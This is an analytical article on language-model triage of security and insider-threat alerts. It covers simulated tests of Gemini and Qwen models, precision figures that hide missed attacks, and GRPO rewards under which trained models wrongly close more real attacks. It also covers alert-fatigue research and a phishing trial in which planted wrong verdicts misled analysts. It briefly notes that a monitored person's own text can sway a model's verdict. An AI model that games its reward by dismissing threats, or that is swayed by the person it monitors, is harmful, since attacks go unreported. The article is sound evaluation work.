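A system can close more attack alerts yet lose fewer attacks. In another design, rare and severe signals went straight to analysts and Gemini 4 judged the rest. Gemini 4 closed 22 attack alerts and 9 attacks were lost, compared with 21 and 12 when it judged everything.

Insider-threat products may offer less of this protection. Microsoft's product keeps a single alert per user, so wrongly closing that alert could remove everything the software has found about a thief.

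The innocent people who still get escalated also tend to be those whose ordinary work looks most like abuse. Without a model, about half of the false alarms came from activity the simulator had labelled as resembling an attack, such as engineers responding to an incident. After filtering, such activity accounted for three of flash-lite's four false alarms and four of Gemini 4's five. These numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that a filter mostly clears the easy cases.

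A wrong verdict does more harm if the software acts on it. Canale simulated a response system that immediately isolated anything the model classified as malicious with high confidence. It contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes. Simulated analysts who reviewed every alert took 28.7 minutes but contained 32. Of the automatic system's 16 actions a day, about two isolated someone or something innocent.

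### Figures that hide the loss

Flash-lite closed 71% of all alerts and 92% of the false ones, and it raised precision from 57% to 88%. A vendor could accurately cite these figures to present its performance quite favourably, but they don't measure how serious the missed attacks were.

Precision is the share of the remaining alerts that are correct, so it leaves out any attack whose alerts the model has closed. A filter that passed on one correct alert and closed everything else would have a precision of 100%. Recall shows the loss because its denominator is all 73 attacks, but a real company doesn't know how many attacks it has had.

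A low rate of false escalations has the same weakness. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested three triage methods, none of them a language model, on 74,909 real alerts that analysts had labelled. The best method had a benign-escalation fraction of 0.000, but a program that closed every alert would get the same result.

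Even checking a sample of closed alerts may not reveal the problem in a real queue, where attacks are much rarer than in the simulation. There, 36 of the 81 alerts that flash-lite closed concerned attacks, so a sample would expose the errors. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to attacks. At flash-lite's error rates, about 1 in 17,000 of the alerts closed at that centre would concern an attack. An auditor who reopened 500 closed alerts would have a 97% chance of finding no attacks, even if the model were losing 44% of them.

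A fairer comparison is with what analysts could do without the model. If they worked down the unfiltered queue from the highest score and stopped at ten false alarms a day, they would find 41% of the attacks, compared with the 30% that remained after flash-lite filtered the queue and the 37% that remained after Gemini 4 did. Canale repeated the flash-lite test in two more simulated periods, and the unfiltered queue did better in one and about equally well in the other.

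The comparison somewhat favours the unfiltered queue because Canale used the true labels to find the stopping point and because analysts reading the filtered queue saw only about three false alarms a day. Still, a team that can handle ten a day would have found more attacks in this simulation by sorting its alerts than by letting either model close them.

Human reviewers miss attacks too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a team whose analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When they review every alert, false alarms fall about twentyfold, and the share of attacks detected falls from 97% to 89%. The 90% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a buyer would need to compare the attacks a model misses with those missed by the people it replaces. Canale did not test human analysts on the same alerts.

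### Context, search tools and better detectors

Removing the context about people, devices and services lowered flash-lite's recall from 0.30 to 0.21, with no change in false alarms. In this simulation, details such as a person's role and hours helped the model keep real attacks in the queue. Canale tested only complete context against none, whereas companies often have outdated records of roles and teams, especially after a reorganisation.

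A model with too little context can do worse than a crude rule. *CT0* (2026) ranked about 47,000 groups of alerts with a model that was given little more than the detection rule's name and a rough count. When analysts could review a quarter of the queue, the model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Sorting by the number of alerts per group kept 42.4%, and random selection would have kept about 25%.

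Search tools also changed the result. In one variant, the model received no prepared context and looked up people and recent events itself.

| | Recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite, prepared context | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite, search tools | 0.47 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 4, prepared context | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, search tools | 0.41 | 9.3 |

Both models kept more attacks and more false alarms when they ran their own searches. But in ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 became more likely to close an attack after its searches found nothing. The effect of search tools seems to depend on the model and on what the logs contain, so a company would have to measure it on its own alerts.

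Better detectors made the largest difference. Tuned graph fusion, which suppresses rules that keep firing on harmless activity, found 67% of the attacks in the same two days and raised 12.7 false alarms a day without a language model. Across three simulated periods, Canale let Gemini 4 judge every alert from a version of this detector and close any of them. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 3.3 a day, and the model dismissed 4 of the 127 detected attacks, or 3%, compared with 31% in the original test.

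The main reason is probably that graph fusion raises alerts on several of the accounts and machines an attack touches. If the model closes one alert, another usually remains. This helps against an intruder who moves between systems, but an employee who copies files they are allowed to open may touch only one account and raise only one alert.

The additional alerts can also name innocent people. Canale counts an alert as correct if any event behind it belongs to an attack, whoever the alert names. By that standard, an alert naming Chris, the employee in OrgForge-IT whose account a colleague took over, would count as correct. The simulation's precision figures therefore do not measure how often an escalation names the person responsible.

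### Real evidence, wrong verdict

Every event the models cited was in the evidence, so invented facts did not cause the lost attacks. When an alert concerned a real attack, 56% of the events flash-lite cited and 68% of those Gemini 4 cited belonged to that attack.

Chance was not the main cause either, at least for flash-lite. Canale reran it on the same 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up, and every verdict was identical, so a second run of the same model would have recovered nothing.

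The models' stated confidence was of limited help. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a forecaster who always answers 50%, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

Canale's prompt may explain some of the lost attacks. It includes a warning that innocent activity often looks suspicious, with six examples, such as on-call engineers who use emergency access during incidents. It does not include a warning that closing an attack is worse than passing on a false alarm. Tsegai and colleagues stated this explicitly in their instructions for AIDA, and their system missed few attacks. Canale used only one prompt, so nobody knows how many of the lost attacks a more cautious prompt would have caught.

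Text written by the monitored person can also sway the verdict.

### A reward that favours closing

A company could try to correct these mistakes by training a model on its own past alerts. Canale tested this using 1,208 alerts from ten simulated periods and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware.

The first stage was supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answer for each alert. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards or penalises them. Canale used a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes the answers that did better than the rest of their group more likely (*Minerva*, 2026).

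The reward depended mainly on the verdict, with smaller terms for citing the right events. Suppose an alert has probability p of being an attack.

| Model's verdict | Reward if it is an attack | Reward if it is a false alarm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

Closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it for review when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, where p is the chance of an attack. This is true whenever p is below 0.4. At a 30% chance of attack, closing scores 0.4 on average and review scores 0.15, but few security managers would want to close an alert with a 30% chance of being a theft. Review scores highest only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, because above 0.5 the model scores higher by calling the alert malicious.

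These rewards would be particularly unsuitable for insider alerts. In the hypothetical company of 10,000, a flagged employee had about an 8% chance of being an insider. A model that could not distinguish insiders from other flagged employees would earn an average of 0.84 per alert by closing every alert and 0.04 by sending them all for review.

More generally, let the penalty for closing a real attack be L, the reward for reviewing one be r, and the reward for a false alarm be 1 if it is closed and 0 if it is reviewed. Closing an alert then has the higher expected score when p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 1 / (1 + L + r). A company that kept r at 0.5 and wanted closing to score higher only below a 1% chance of attack would have to raise L from 1 to 98.5.

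### Attack types the model had not seen

The untrained Qwen model wrongly closed 84% of 186 new attack alerts. When the training data included every attack type, supervised training reduced this to 27%, and one run of reinforcement learning reduced it further to 16%. Flash-lite wrongly closed 45% of the same alerts.

The results were very different when Canale left ten attack types out of training. Four of those types produced a total of 83 alerts that reached triage. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

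| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One epoch, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

All six reinforcement learning runs started from the model trained for one epoch, and each made it wrongly close more alerts about real attacks, both familiar and unfamiliar. After a second epoch of supervised training instead, the model made fewer mistakes of both kinds and closed almost exactly as many false alarms.

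Most of the 83 unfamiliar alerts concern insiders, and 56 involve emergency access used without an incident. The model wrongly closed 25 of these 56 after one supervised epoch, 10 after two, and between 41 and 55 after reinforcement learning with the original rewards. This abuse closely resembles legitimate emergency work, and the clearest difference is that no incident is on record. The model must therefore detect a missing record, while its instructions list emergency access during incidents as a common innocent activity.

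Canale suggests that the reward explains the extra closures. If the model assigns a low probability to attacks it has never seen, the reward favours closing them. This hypothesis can't be checked directly from the models' answers because every trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 each time, the same number used in all the supervised examples.

To test the idea, Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, so that closing an alert would be the better choice only when the chance of attack was below about 15%. The share of unfamiliar attacks wrongly closed fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 67% to 70% in the other.

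GRPO's arithmetic partly explains why the larger penalty had so little effect. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's spread. If one of eight answers closes an attack and the other seven send it for review, the closure scores −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because a larger penalty increases the distance from the average and the spread by the same factor. The penalty's size matters only in groups with at least three different rewards. Also, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contributed to training, because in the rest all eight answers earned the same reward.

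Reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures in the run with every attack type, which complicates the explanation further. Canale suggests that the reward may pull a model towards a certain rate of closing alerts, whether it starts above or below that rate. This is also a guess, because there was only one run of that kind.

Reinforcement learning can improve triage under other conditions. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) tested a system on real alerts from laptops and servers that people had labelled. The system confidently recognised 65% of harmless alerts and 53% of malicious ones, compared with 22% and 35% for a model that only learned to give the label. The system's training combined reinforcement learning with other stages, and a separate calibration step determined which verdicts counted as confident. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI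 to Reason Through Detection Triage*, which appears to describe the same work, adds that the company took steps to keep its search for a good prompt from relying on simple numerical shortcuts.

The choice of reward also mattered in *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which trained another Qwen3-4B model to investigate network-flooding attacks. Its reward compared each step with a ranked checklist of useful findings, and giving more weight to the important findings improved F1 on all five test sets. Neither of these studies concerns insiders or contradicts the finding that a model can improve on familiar attacks while getting worse on new ones.

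### One simulated company and one real network

Canale alone designed the attacks, the detectors, the prompt and the scoring. The main triage test covers 39 detected attacks, so the difference between losing 12 and losing 17 could easily be chance. The evidence that triage loses attacks is stronger, because flash-lite closed a similar share of attack alerts across three simulated periods.

Other triage systems have better reported results. *CORTEX* (2025) cites low false-negative rates for two earlier ones, including one that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. But if a test treats those decisions as the truth, it counts a missed attack as a correct closure whenever the analysts missed it too.

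Besides complete logs, the simulated company has tables that connect each device to its owner and each service to its team. A model in a real company would often have less information.

The detectors performed poorly on real logs even before triage. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which authorised testers had attacked the network. Behaviour baselines found 37% of the 169 attack cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to ten or even 100 false alarms a day, only one method found any attacks, through a single alert that covered 19 cases. A language model filtering that queue would have had almost no attacks to keep or discard. The testers' logins looked like the millions of times a legitimate user logs in to a machine for the first time, and with only one kind of log, the detectors had little else to compare them with.

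## Alert fatigue and the cost of false escalations

Even when the triage model escalates a real threat, the analyst may dismiss it. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care that comes from handling many alerts, most of them false. The term covers three problems. Analysts have too little time, they learn to expect false alerts, and they get tired during a shift. These problems need different remedies. Hiring another analyst gives the team more time, but it does little to change what analysts expect if they haven't seen a real case in two years.

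Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define a team as suffering from alert fatigue when at least one of three measures exceeds a limit appropriate to its site: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. The undecided share measures lack of time, and the drop in accuracy measures tiredness. But the false-positive share is a poor guide to whether analysts have stopped believing the alerts, because analysts who no longer believe them label almost nothing malicious. The share therefore falls as distrust grows.

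### When the alerts need more minutes than the team has

A security team can keep up with its alerts only if reviewing them takes less time than its analysts have. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) applies this to a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 750 hours to review, which would require nearly 94 analysts working eight hours without a break. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which presents the company's AI platform as a solution. The calculation also assumes that analysts open every alert separately, although they can often close duplicates together.

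Insider-risk teams get fewer alerts, but they are also smaller. Suppose three analysts each have six hours a day for triage, 1,080 minutes in all, and an alert takes 15 minutes on average. They can handle 72 alerts a day. If 80 arrive, eight are left over every evening:

backlog after t days = t × (alerts per day − available minutes / minutes per alert)

After 27 working days, 216 alerts are waiting, which is three full days of work. If the analysts take the oldest alert first, and the alert about Joan's Tuesday-night download joins the queue on Wednesday morning, they reach it on the following Monday, after her last day on Friday. Even if the flow drops back to 60 alerts a day, the team needs another 18 working days to clear the backlog.

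### Why an insider case takes longer

An analyst investigating a malware alert can often compare the file with known malicious ones, disconnect the laptop and ask its owner, who is usually glad to help, what happened.

The analyst can't ask around about Joan without spreading suspicion about her. Her manager knows whether she was supposed to copy the archive, but might warn her or be involved. The personnel department has the facts about her resignation, and a lawyer may have to approve reading her messages. A case that takes a few hours of work can stay open for a week while the analyst waits for these people to reply.

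Even ordinary security teams struggle to get context. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed an analyst whose team saw a flood of unusual network traffic. The networking team sat next to them and didn't know what it was either. The traffic came from a newly installed security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. Personnel information may be no easier to get. In the *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), only about a quarter of respondents listed a warning from the personnel department about a termination as a trigger for a response.

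Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long insider cases take. If a case takes ten hours of work, one false escalation takes as much work as triaging 40 alerts at 15 minutes each. In the hypothetical company of 10,000, investigating the roughly 100 innocent people the detector flagged would take about 1,000 hours. The second stage cuts that to about 100 hours, which is a strong argument for AI triage even though that stage also missed three insiders.

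Most of the burden of a false escalation falls on people other than the analyst who escalates. Escalating may even be the analyst's quickest way to be rid of a difficult alert. Alahmadi and colleagues found a related incentive at companies that monitor other firms' networks, where analysts forward many doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines.

### Expecting the next alert to be false

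People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

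Psychologists separate two possible causes of missed targets: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier research consistently attributes the misses mainly to a stricter criterion. Suppose an analyst misses 7% of real cases and wrongly escalates 7% of innocent ones. Under the usual bell-curve model, raising the criterion until misses reach 30% cuts false escalations to about 0.8%, with no change in sensitivity. This part of fatigue therefore means that fewer innocent employees are investigated but more thieves are missed. A stricter criterion is a partly sensible response to a low base rate, but it becomes a mistake when missing a thief does much more harm than a needless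 investigation.

Feedback affects how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which people needed more evidence when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Analysts rarely find out that they wrongly closed an alert, but they may well hear that an escalation was false. This one-sided feedback could make them more likely to close alerts, though these experiments didn't test that.

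The experiment closest to alert triage had a less worrying result. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, gave 52 volunteers simulated alarms about "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The volunteers came from computer-security courses, computing mailing lists and a university's IT security office, so few can have been working analysts. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The results below exclude one participant who failed an attention check.

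| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alarms escalated | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Median precision of escalations | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean share of decisions that were right | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The base rate alone explains most of the drop in precision, which Layman and Roden treat as worse performance. A person who escalates about 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 0.80 with the first set and about 0.40 with the second. People who saw mostly false alarms also took longer over each one instead of dismissing them without much thought, at least within a session of about an hour. That extra time makes a backlog worse.

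Rarer attacks may have a stronger effect. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, but each person at that rate saw only three. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues) describes a harsher design, in which people judge 1,000 alarms at a simulated guarded site and the last one is always an attack. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories on this work describe a "no threat" bias when false alarms are common, but also report shortcomings in the second experiment.

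Research on warnings mostly supports this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews studies in which frequent false alarms lowered people's trust in an alarm system and made them respond more slowly and less often. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings, and some earlier simulator studies also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

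### Tiredness over a shift

There is much less evidence that analysts get worse as a shift goes on. Layman and Roden's volunteers decided faster towards the end, but practice could explain this as easily as fatigue, and their session lasted only an hour, much less than a shift. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, offers some support. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments use signals that appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An alert also stays on the screen, so a tired analyst can reread it.

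No study seems to have measured how working analysts' accuracy changes over the course of a shift. It is reasonable to suspect that tiredness makes them less accurate, but there are few measurements to support this. A security team could test it by adding alerts with known answers at different times of day.

### What "99% false positives" means

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners who handle alerts and interviewed 21 staff in seven security operations centres, five of which monitor other organisations' networks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

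The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate in an interview. The survey answers vary widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were what one analyst called "benign triggers", where the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a shop that sold drop tables set off an alarm for database attacks with every sale, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Analysts distinguished these alarms from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened.

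*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem. This may be because they counted only the detector's own mistakes as false positives, and so reported far fewer of them.

If Joan is handing over her work, her alert is a benign trigger. She did copy 1,400 files at night, so a more accurate detector would still flag her.

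The interviews are good evidence of how analysts reason, but not of how common the problem is. Managers chose who to put forward for interviews, most of the organisations were in the security industry, and the study was not specifically about insider alerts.

### What the surveys count

SANS, a security training organisation, published its newest survey of security operations centres, with 444 respondents, in June 2026. Crowley reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The published findings include little about how many alerts go unread. The most common performance measure, used by 70% of respondents, is the number of incidents handled, which a team can raise by escalating more innocent people.

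Figures for alert volume usually come from vendor surveys. In February 2026, Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security specialists, who reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day and said 63% went unhandled. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre") that these figures are self-reported, not counted from the respondents' systems.

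*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 Vectra survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. A team that handled the same number in 2026 would have left only about half of the 3,000 daily alerts untouched. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies, but the comparison does not support the idea that cutting alerts by a third greatly reduces the share left untouched.

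### Alerts set off by employees' AI tools

Employees' own AI tools have started to add to the alert load. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that Intezer, a vendor of AI alert investigation, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts and found that some 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from the use of AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

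Intezer classified 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. Coding agents cause most of the noise. They open command shells, read stored passwords and set up network tunnels as part of legitimate work, and these actions resemble the start of a break-in.

At an organisation with 3,000 alerts a day, 0.43% is about 13 a day. Another eightfold rise would bring that to about 100, or 17 hours of work a day at ten minutes each.

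Insider teams have an additional problem because an agent often acts through an employee's account. If Joan had asked a coding agent to tidy the project archive, it might have opened hundreds of files in minutes, and the activity would be logged under her name. The more serious leaks may raise no alert. According to Intezer, pasting documents into a chatbot or granting an AI service access to company data rarely triggers detectors on laptops. Its "attack" category covers only confirmed break-ins, so the 0.02% doesn't measure how often employees misuse AI.

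### What remains after a model has filtered the queue

A triage model removes the easy alerts first, so the number of alerts falls faster than the workload. Suppose 60 of the insider team's 80 daily alerts take five minutes each and the other 20 take 45. If a model correctly closes the 60 easy ones, the queue shrinks by 75% but the workload by only 25%, from 1,200 minutes to 900. That still brings the team back under its limit of 1,080 minutes.

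The model also adds a write-up for analysts to read. If checking it against the logs adds ten minutes to each of the 20 remaining alerts, the total is 1,100 minutes and the backlog starts to grow again. A good write-up could instead save time by collecting the evidence in one place. Whether the write-ups save time overall depends on how often the model is wrong and how hard its errors are to spot. Antipov gives the example of a server whose clock runs late, which can lead a model to construct a convincing but false sequence of events.

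Conklin and colleagues argue that AI systems already produce explanations faster than people can review them. They propose showing busy operators, such as a submarine crew, fewer low-value alerts, but have not tested the idea. This approach might be risky for insider alerts, since an employee could wait to act until a busy week, such as one with mass redundancies.

Analysts may also find it hard to judge an explanation even when they can judge the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the right decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. An analyst who recognises a false alarm from experience but can't say why may struggle to find the flaw in a fluent argument that the threat is real. Crowley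 likewise warns of confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge.

Analysts also have to follow up on "uncertain" verdicts. In the test by Eilertsen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave only "uncertain" verdicts on the quiet period. No one appears to have published how often products give this verdict in daily use.

Filtering could lead analysts to expect real cases more often, though. In the company of 10,000, the second stage raises the share of real insiders among the people under review from 8% to 37%, and an analyst who finds a real case every few days has good reason to stay alert. Staying alert is harder for anyone who checks the alerts the model closed, because real insiders are rare among them. Sawyer and Hancock describe a similar "prevalence paradox", in which automation makes attacks rarer and people become more likely to miss those that remain.

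### Ranking without closing

A team can save much of this time without letting a model close any alerts. If the insider team can read only 72 of 80 alerts, sorting the queue by suspicion leaves the eight least suspicious unread instead of the eight newest. An analyst might then see Joan's alert on Wednesday.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how well simple statistics can do the sorting. Their method gives an alert a higher score if:

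- its rule has a high severity level;
- many alerts occur close together on the same machine;
- several different rules fire there within about an hour;
- alerts of its type are rare;
- alerts of its type do not recur at regular intervals.

The final score is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the variety of rules. For each of eight datasets, Uetz and colleagues set the weights using the other seven. The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. The table covers the two datasets with the lowest share of real alerts.

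| | AIT-ADS Suricata | DEDALE Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| Real alerts | 44 | 51 |
| Real alerts in the top 10%, combined score | 43 | 50 |
| Real alerts in the top 10%, severity only (average) | 28.6 | 7.7 |

The program ranks about 400 alerts a second on a desktop computer and uses no language model. Uetz and colleagues reasonably argue that methods requiring more computing power should have to beat it. They did not test whether analysts using the ranking felt or performed better.

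A team that reads only the top 10% of its ranked alerts has in practice closed the rest, at least for the day. In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, written for Intezer, Schonberg (2026) argues that leaving low-severity alerts uninvestigated is no longer defensible. But unlike a closed alert, a low-ranked one stays in the queue, where a later event can raise its score or an analyst can reach it when there is time.

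The results will probably be worse for insiders. All the attacks in these datasets were staged intrusions, and only one dataset contains ordinary activity from a real company. An intruder tends to set off several rules on one machine, which raises the score. Joan's midnight download and copy to a USB drive might also set off several rules, even if she is innocent, while an employee who steals a few files a week might only ever set off one.

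## How analysts decide when a model has already given a verdict

A ranked queue leaves the judgement on each alert to the analyst, but triage agents usually also attach a verdict, so the analyst knows the model's answer before looking at the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer even when the evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software did not flag. In insider-threat work, the first can put an innocent employee under investigation, and the second can leave a thief with access.

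The best measurements of both come from suspicious emails, not insider alerts.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported ones turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts these reports. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for Microsoft with 167 outside security analysts, who each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

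- Control (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56) saw the emails flagged by the agent first, with its verdict and a short written rationale for every email.
- Blind (59) had the same order as Aware, but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The agent had sorted all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono planted errors. Every queue held five malicious emails, one of them wrongly labelled "not malicious". It also held 20 harmless emails, one of them wrongly labelled "malicious". The false verdicts came with plausible rationales. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the rationale written for a genuine one. The agent therefore appeared to catch 80% of malicious emails and to be right about 80% of those it flagged, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Bono told the Aware group that "malicious" verdicts were 80% correct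 and "not malicious" verdicts 95% correct.

In the product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts read only the rest. If the agent made no mistakes and 12% of the emails in the queue were malicious, the Aware group would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. With the planted error rates and a 20% malicious share, it would find 3.1 times as many. Based on the Blind group's results, the shorter queue accounts for 83% of the gain in both scenarios, and the verdicts and explanations account for 17%.

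When the Aware analysts read all 25 emails, they took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 for the Control group, a difference that could be chance. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) But the Aware analysts spent about 50% longer than the Control group on each malicious email.

The measure of productivity has a gap that matters for triage:

finds per minute = agent's precision × share of true flags the analyst confirms / minutes per flagged email

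The agent's recall does not appear in it so, like precision, it takes no account of the malicious emails that the agent closes.

### What the planted errors did

The table gives the share of decisions that analysts got wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware: saw the verdict | Control: did not |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, agent said "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
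| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed a malicious email, from about 9 of 52 to 26 of 56. But correct verdicts on harmless emails reduced the share that analysts called malicious from 35% when they worked alone to 14%.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's accusations. The trial, with one such email per analyst, is too small to be sure of that. The verdicts could have raised the share of analysts who called the email malicious by more than 20 percentage points. Whatever the verdicts' effect, more than half of the Aware analysts called the harmless email malicious. If human review worked like this for insider alerts, it would clear fewer than half of the innocent people a model flagged.

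The order of the queue might also explain some of the 29-point gap in missed emails. The Aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email among the last 20, after the flagged ones, while the Control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show whether order contributed to the gap, but Bono reports only the Aware and Control rates.

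An analyst who trusted the 95% figure would start from a 5% chance that a cleared email was malicious. Control analysts called 83% of the malicious emails in question malicious, and 35% of ordinary harmless ones, so a typical analyst's suspicion multiplies the odds by 0.83 / 0.35, or about 2.4, which raises the chance to only 11%. Bono's scoring gave four points for a correct "malicious" and one for a correct "not malicious", so overriding the agent was worthwhile only above a 20% chance. The typical analyst would therefore have scored most by accepting every "not malicious" verdict, and it would be unfair to blame the missed emails on laziness. Telling people to be more careful does little about this, because agreeing is the better choice until a missed threat is penalized much more heavily or the analyst has better evidence.

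### Should people review what the agent closes?

Bono takes the 46% as support for letting the agent close emails without review. Analysts mostly agree with its "not malicious" verdicts, so having them read those emails takes time and achieves little.

The same number can support nearly the opposite conclusion, that review by analysts who see the agent's verdict is a weak safeguard. If they miss almost half of the agent's mistakes, a company needs a check on closures that doesn't start from the agent's answer.

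Which conclusion is right depends mostly on how many malicious emails the agent misses. If its recall is r, and analysts confirm 88% of the malicious emails it flags, the share of all malicious emails found is:

0.88 × r + q × (1 − r)

Here q is the share of wrongly closed emails that a review recovers. It is 0 with no review, 0.54 if the reviewers see the model's verdict, and 0.83 if they don't.

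| Agent's recall | Nobody reviews closures | Reviewers see the verdict | Reviewers don't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 60% | 53% | 74% | 86% |

At 99% recall, Bono's recommendation is plainly right. At 80% recall, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's own measurements, closing without review catches 70% of malicious emails, while the Control group caught 79% without an agent. Bono does not count this as a loss because the difference is not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop of several points.

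Reviewing closed emails still takes a lot of time. In the trial's queue, analysts found a phishing email about every four minutes when they reviewed the flagged emails, and would find one about every 67 minutes if they reviewed the 20 closed ones. A company might reasonably skip that second review for phishing, where it has other defences, but not for theft by staff.

The table probably overstates how well both forms of review work. Bono planted the errors on emails the agent had judged correctly, whereas the agent's own mistakes are likely to involve emails that also fool people. Analysts who review closed alerts all day would also see far fewer threats than one in 20.

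In a vendor-backed study, analysts using Dropzone AI's agent were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate than those working by hand, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that the more than 140 participants investigated only escalated alerts. The results therefore don't show how analysts handle alerts the AI has closed.

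### An AI companion in a working security team

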